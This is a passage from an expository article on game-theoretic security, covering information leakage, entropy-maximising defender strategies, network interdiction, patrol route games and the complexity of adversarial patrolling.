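| {1, 2} with probability 2/3, {3, 4} with probability 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −4/3 |
| The most random mixture of all six pairs with the same coverage | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | about −0.91 |
| {1, 2} with probability 5/9, {1, 3} and {1, 4} with probability 2/9 each | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −1/3 |

In the first row, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open, and the defender gets −1. An attacker who sees no guard there strikes target 1, and the defender gets −2. The strategy in the last row is optimal. It always guards target 1, so the leak gives the attacker no information.

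To compute such a strategy, let x_ij be the probability that targets i and j are both guarded. If the attacker sees a guard at i and then strikes j, this case contributes

r_j x_ij + c_j (x_i − x_ij)

to the defender's expected payoff. The formula is linear, so the defender can still use a linear program, with one variable for each pair of targets.

The best response in this program is the set of k targets with the largest total weight, where both single targets and pairs of targets have weights. Finding it includes, as a special case, the densest k-subgraph problem, which asks for the k vertices of a graph with the most edges between them. For example, a graph has 10 vertices that are all joined to one another exactly when its densest set of 10 vertices contains 45 edges. The best-response problem is therefore NP-hard, even though sorting is enough to solve it in the same game without a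 leak.

A hard best response does not by itself prove that the game is hard, as the example of guards on a complete graph showed. The proofs in the 2015 paper concern the best response and optimisation over the region of possible pair probabilities, and Xu and colleagues call these results evidence of difficulty. The same research group later cited the paper for the stronger claim that computing the defender's optimal strategy is NP-hard. Proving that claim would need a further argument, because some lists of pair weights cannot arise from the payoffs of a leakage game.

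If only m targets can leak, the best response is easier to compute. An algorithm can try all 2^m choices of which of these targets to guard (eight choices when m = 3). For each choice, every other target has a fixed value, equal to its own weight plus its pair weights with the guarded leaking targets. The algorithm then fills the remaining places with the most valuable of these other targets.

### Randomness as a defence against leaks

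The defender often does not know which targets leak. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, point out that some information leakage is unavoidable. If all the guards are always in use, seeing one at a target means fewer are left for the rest. They prove that learning the status of one target reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the others on average, unless that target is always or never guarded.

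The usual algorithms make this worse. Column generation and the decomposition into n + 1 allocations both produce short lists of rosters, so the attacker has few possibilities to tell apart. In an example with two rangers, four areas and three times of day, three rosters produce the coverage. A poacher who checks one area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unprotected in the afternoon.

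Their remedy keeps the coverage probabilities but chooses the most random (highest-entropy) mixed strategy that produces them. In the four-target game above, this improves the defender's payoff from −4/3 to about −0.91. It misses most of the possible gain because the best strategy also changes the coverage. However, the method needs no assumption about which target leaks. In their experiments, a strategy built for the wrong leak could be worse than ignoring leaks, because it moves guards towards targets that the attacker does not plan to use.

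An easy best response does not make this method easy. The mixture usually contains exponentially many allocations, so the algorithm draws one at random instead of listing them. It can do this in polynomial time exactly when a weighted count of the allocations in E can be computed in polynomial time. For interchangeable guards, a simple recursion over the targets computes this count. But for many structures, counting is much harder than finding the best allocation. For example, a matching algorithm quickly finds the heaviest way to pair guards with posts, but counting all the perfect pairings is #P-hard, where #P is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP. Xu and colleagues prove that finding the most random strategy is #P-hard in general, and give polynomial-time algorithms for some special cases and faster heuristics for others. When they wrote, the Federal Air Marshal Service's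 software was due to include the method, pending tests.

### Attackers who travel

A smuggler crossing a border region chooses a route, and a network can have exponentially many routes. Černý and colleagues trace the study of such problems, known as network interdiction, to Wollmer's 1964 work. In the classic form, the defender can place guards on any roads, while the attacker has to follow a path.

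A game with a long list of routes can still be easy to solve. Suppose each of k guards watches one road and catches any smuggler who uses it. Let c be the smallest number of roads whose closure would cut off every route, and suppose c is at least k. The defender can watch k of these c roads at random. Every route uses at least one of them, so the defender catches the smuggler with probability at least k/c. By a theorem of Karl Menger, there are also c routes that share no roads. If the smuggler picks one of these at random, the guards can block at most k of them, so they catch the smuggler with probability at most k/c. Both strategies are therefore optimal. Yet the defender's best response to an arbitrary mixture of routes is a maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. This is another game that is easy to solve because its equilibrium is simple and avoids the hard cases.

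In the layered graph games of Černý and colleagues, guards also have to travel. When a single meeting with a guard ends the attack, the attacker's best response can itself be hard to find, even if the defender uses only a few patrols.

The maximum cut problem shows why. It asks for a way to split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The attacker passes through one stage for each vertex and takes the upper or lower road at each stage. For each edge uv there are two patrols. One watches the upper road at stage u and the lower road at stage v, and the other watches the lower road at u and the upper road at v. Neither watches a road at any other stage. The defender picks one of these patrols at random.

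An attacker who takes the same kind of road at u and v meets both patrols for that edge, and one who takes different kinds avoids exactly one of them. The safest route therefore corresponds to a maximum cut, which is NP-hard to find. For a triangle, a maximum cut contains two of the three edges, so the attacker avoids two of the six patrols and escapes with probability 1/3. If the attacker only received a penalty for each meeting, the expected penalties would add up across stages, and taking the road with the lower expected penalty at each stage would be optimal.

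Since both sides have too many routes to list, column generation for the defender alone is not enough. Černý and colleagues generate routes for both players, as in the Double Oracle algorithm, and use mixed-integer programs to find each best response. They tested this on maps of Lower Manhattan, a state park in New York and the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. The equilibria used very few of the possible routes, and the target values and the network's shape often affected the running time more than its size did.

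### Attackers who watch the patrol

In a patrolling game, the attacker observes the patrol's position and can wait as long as necessary for a good moment to attack. An attack takes a certain time, such as that needed to pick a lock, and fails if the patrol visits the target before the attack is complete. Randomising the starting point gives no protection, because the attacker sees where the patrol is.

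*Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) gives an example with three targets, each one minute's walk from a central point. If every attack takes six minutes, the patrol can visit the targets in turn, because a full round takes six minutes. If an attack takes four minutes on target 1 and eight on the others, the patrol can return to target 1 after each visit to target 2 or 3, so that it reaches target 1 every four minutes and each of the others every eight.

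Both plans require the patrol to remember where it has been. A patrol that chooses its next move based only on its current position can do much worse. Suppose there are two targets, each a minute from the centre, and an attack takes four minutes. A patrol that alternates between the targets stops every attack. If the patrol instead tosses a coin whenever it reaches the centre, the attacker can wait until it sets off for target 2 and then strike target 1. The patrol is back at the centre after two minutes. Half the time, the coin sends it to target 2 again, and the attack succeeds because the patrol cannot reach target 1 in time.

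To prevent all damage, the patrol must never leave any target alone for longer than an attack takes, since a patient attacker would eventually exploit a longer gap. In *The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete*, Ho and Ouaknine (2014) prove that deciding whether drones can keep returning to every target often enough is PSPACE-complete, even for a single drone. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. An earlier paper had claimed that the problem with one drone was NP-complete, but Ho and Ouaknine give a counterexample to a crucial step in its proof.

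The extra difficulty arises because the drone must keep visiting the targets for ever. If it had to reach each target only once, before a deadline, the problem would be NP-complete, because a proposed route would be short enough to check. An endless schedule can always take the form of a repeating cycle, but the cycle is not guaranteed to be short.

Ho and Ouaknine's reduction starts from a periodic version of satisfiability. The input is a list of clauses about the values of some variables today and tomorrow, and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be given values on every future day so that the clauses always hold. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations of values for one day, and the sequence may have to pass through a large share of them before it repeats. In the drone problem, each lap represents one day. The drone can fly through a group of targets in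 one of two directions, which stand for true and false, and it can reach a clause's target only if its chosen directions make the clause true. The deadlines force the values that one lap assigns to "tomorrow" to match those the next lap assigns to "today".

The problem stays hard even when the defender accepts a little damage. Kůr and colleagues cite a proof that, on a map with n locations, it is NP-hard to decide whether a patrol can keep the expected damage below a limit of at most 1/(2n). They therefore use a heuristic that starts with a memoryless patrol, improves its probabilities, adds memory at the locations where different behaviour on different visits would help most, and repeats while the result improves. In nearly all their tests, the heuristic did better than giving every location the same amount of memory, and it matched plans in which experts had assigned the memory by hand.
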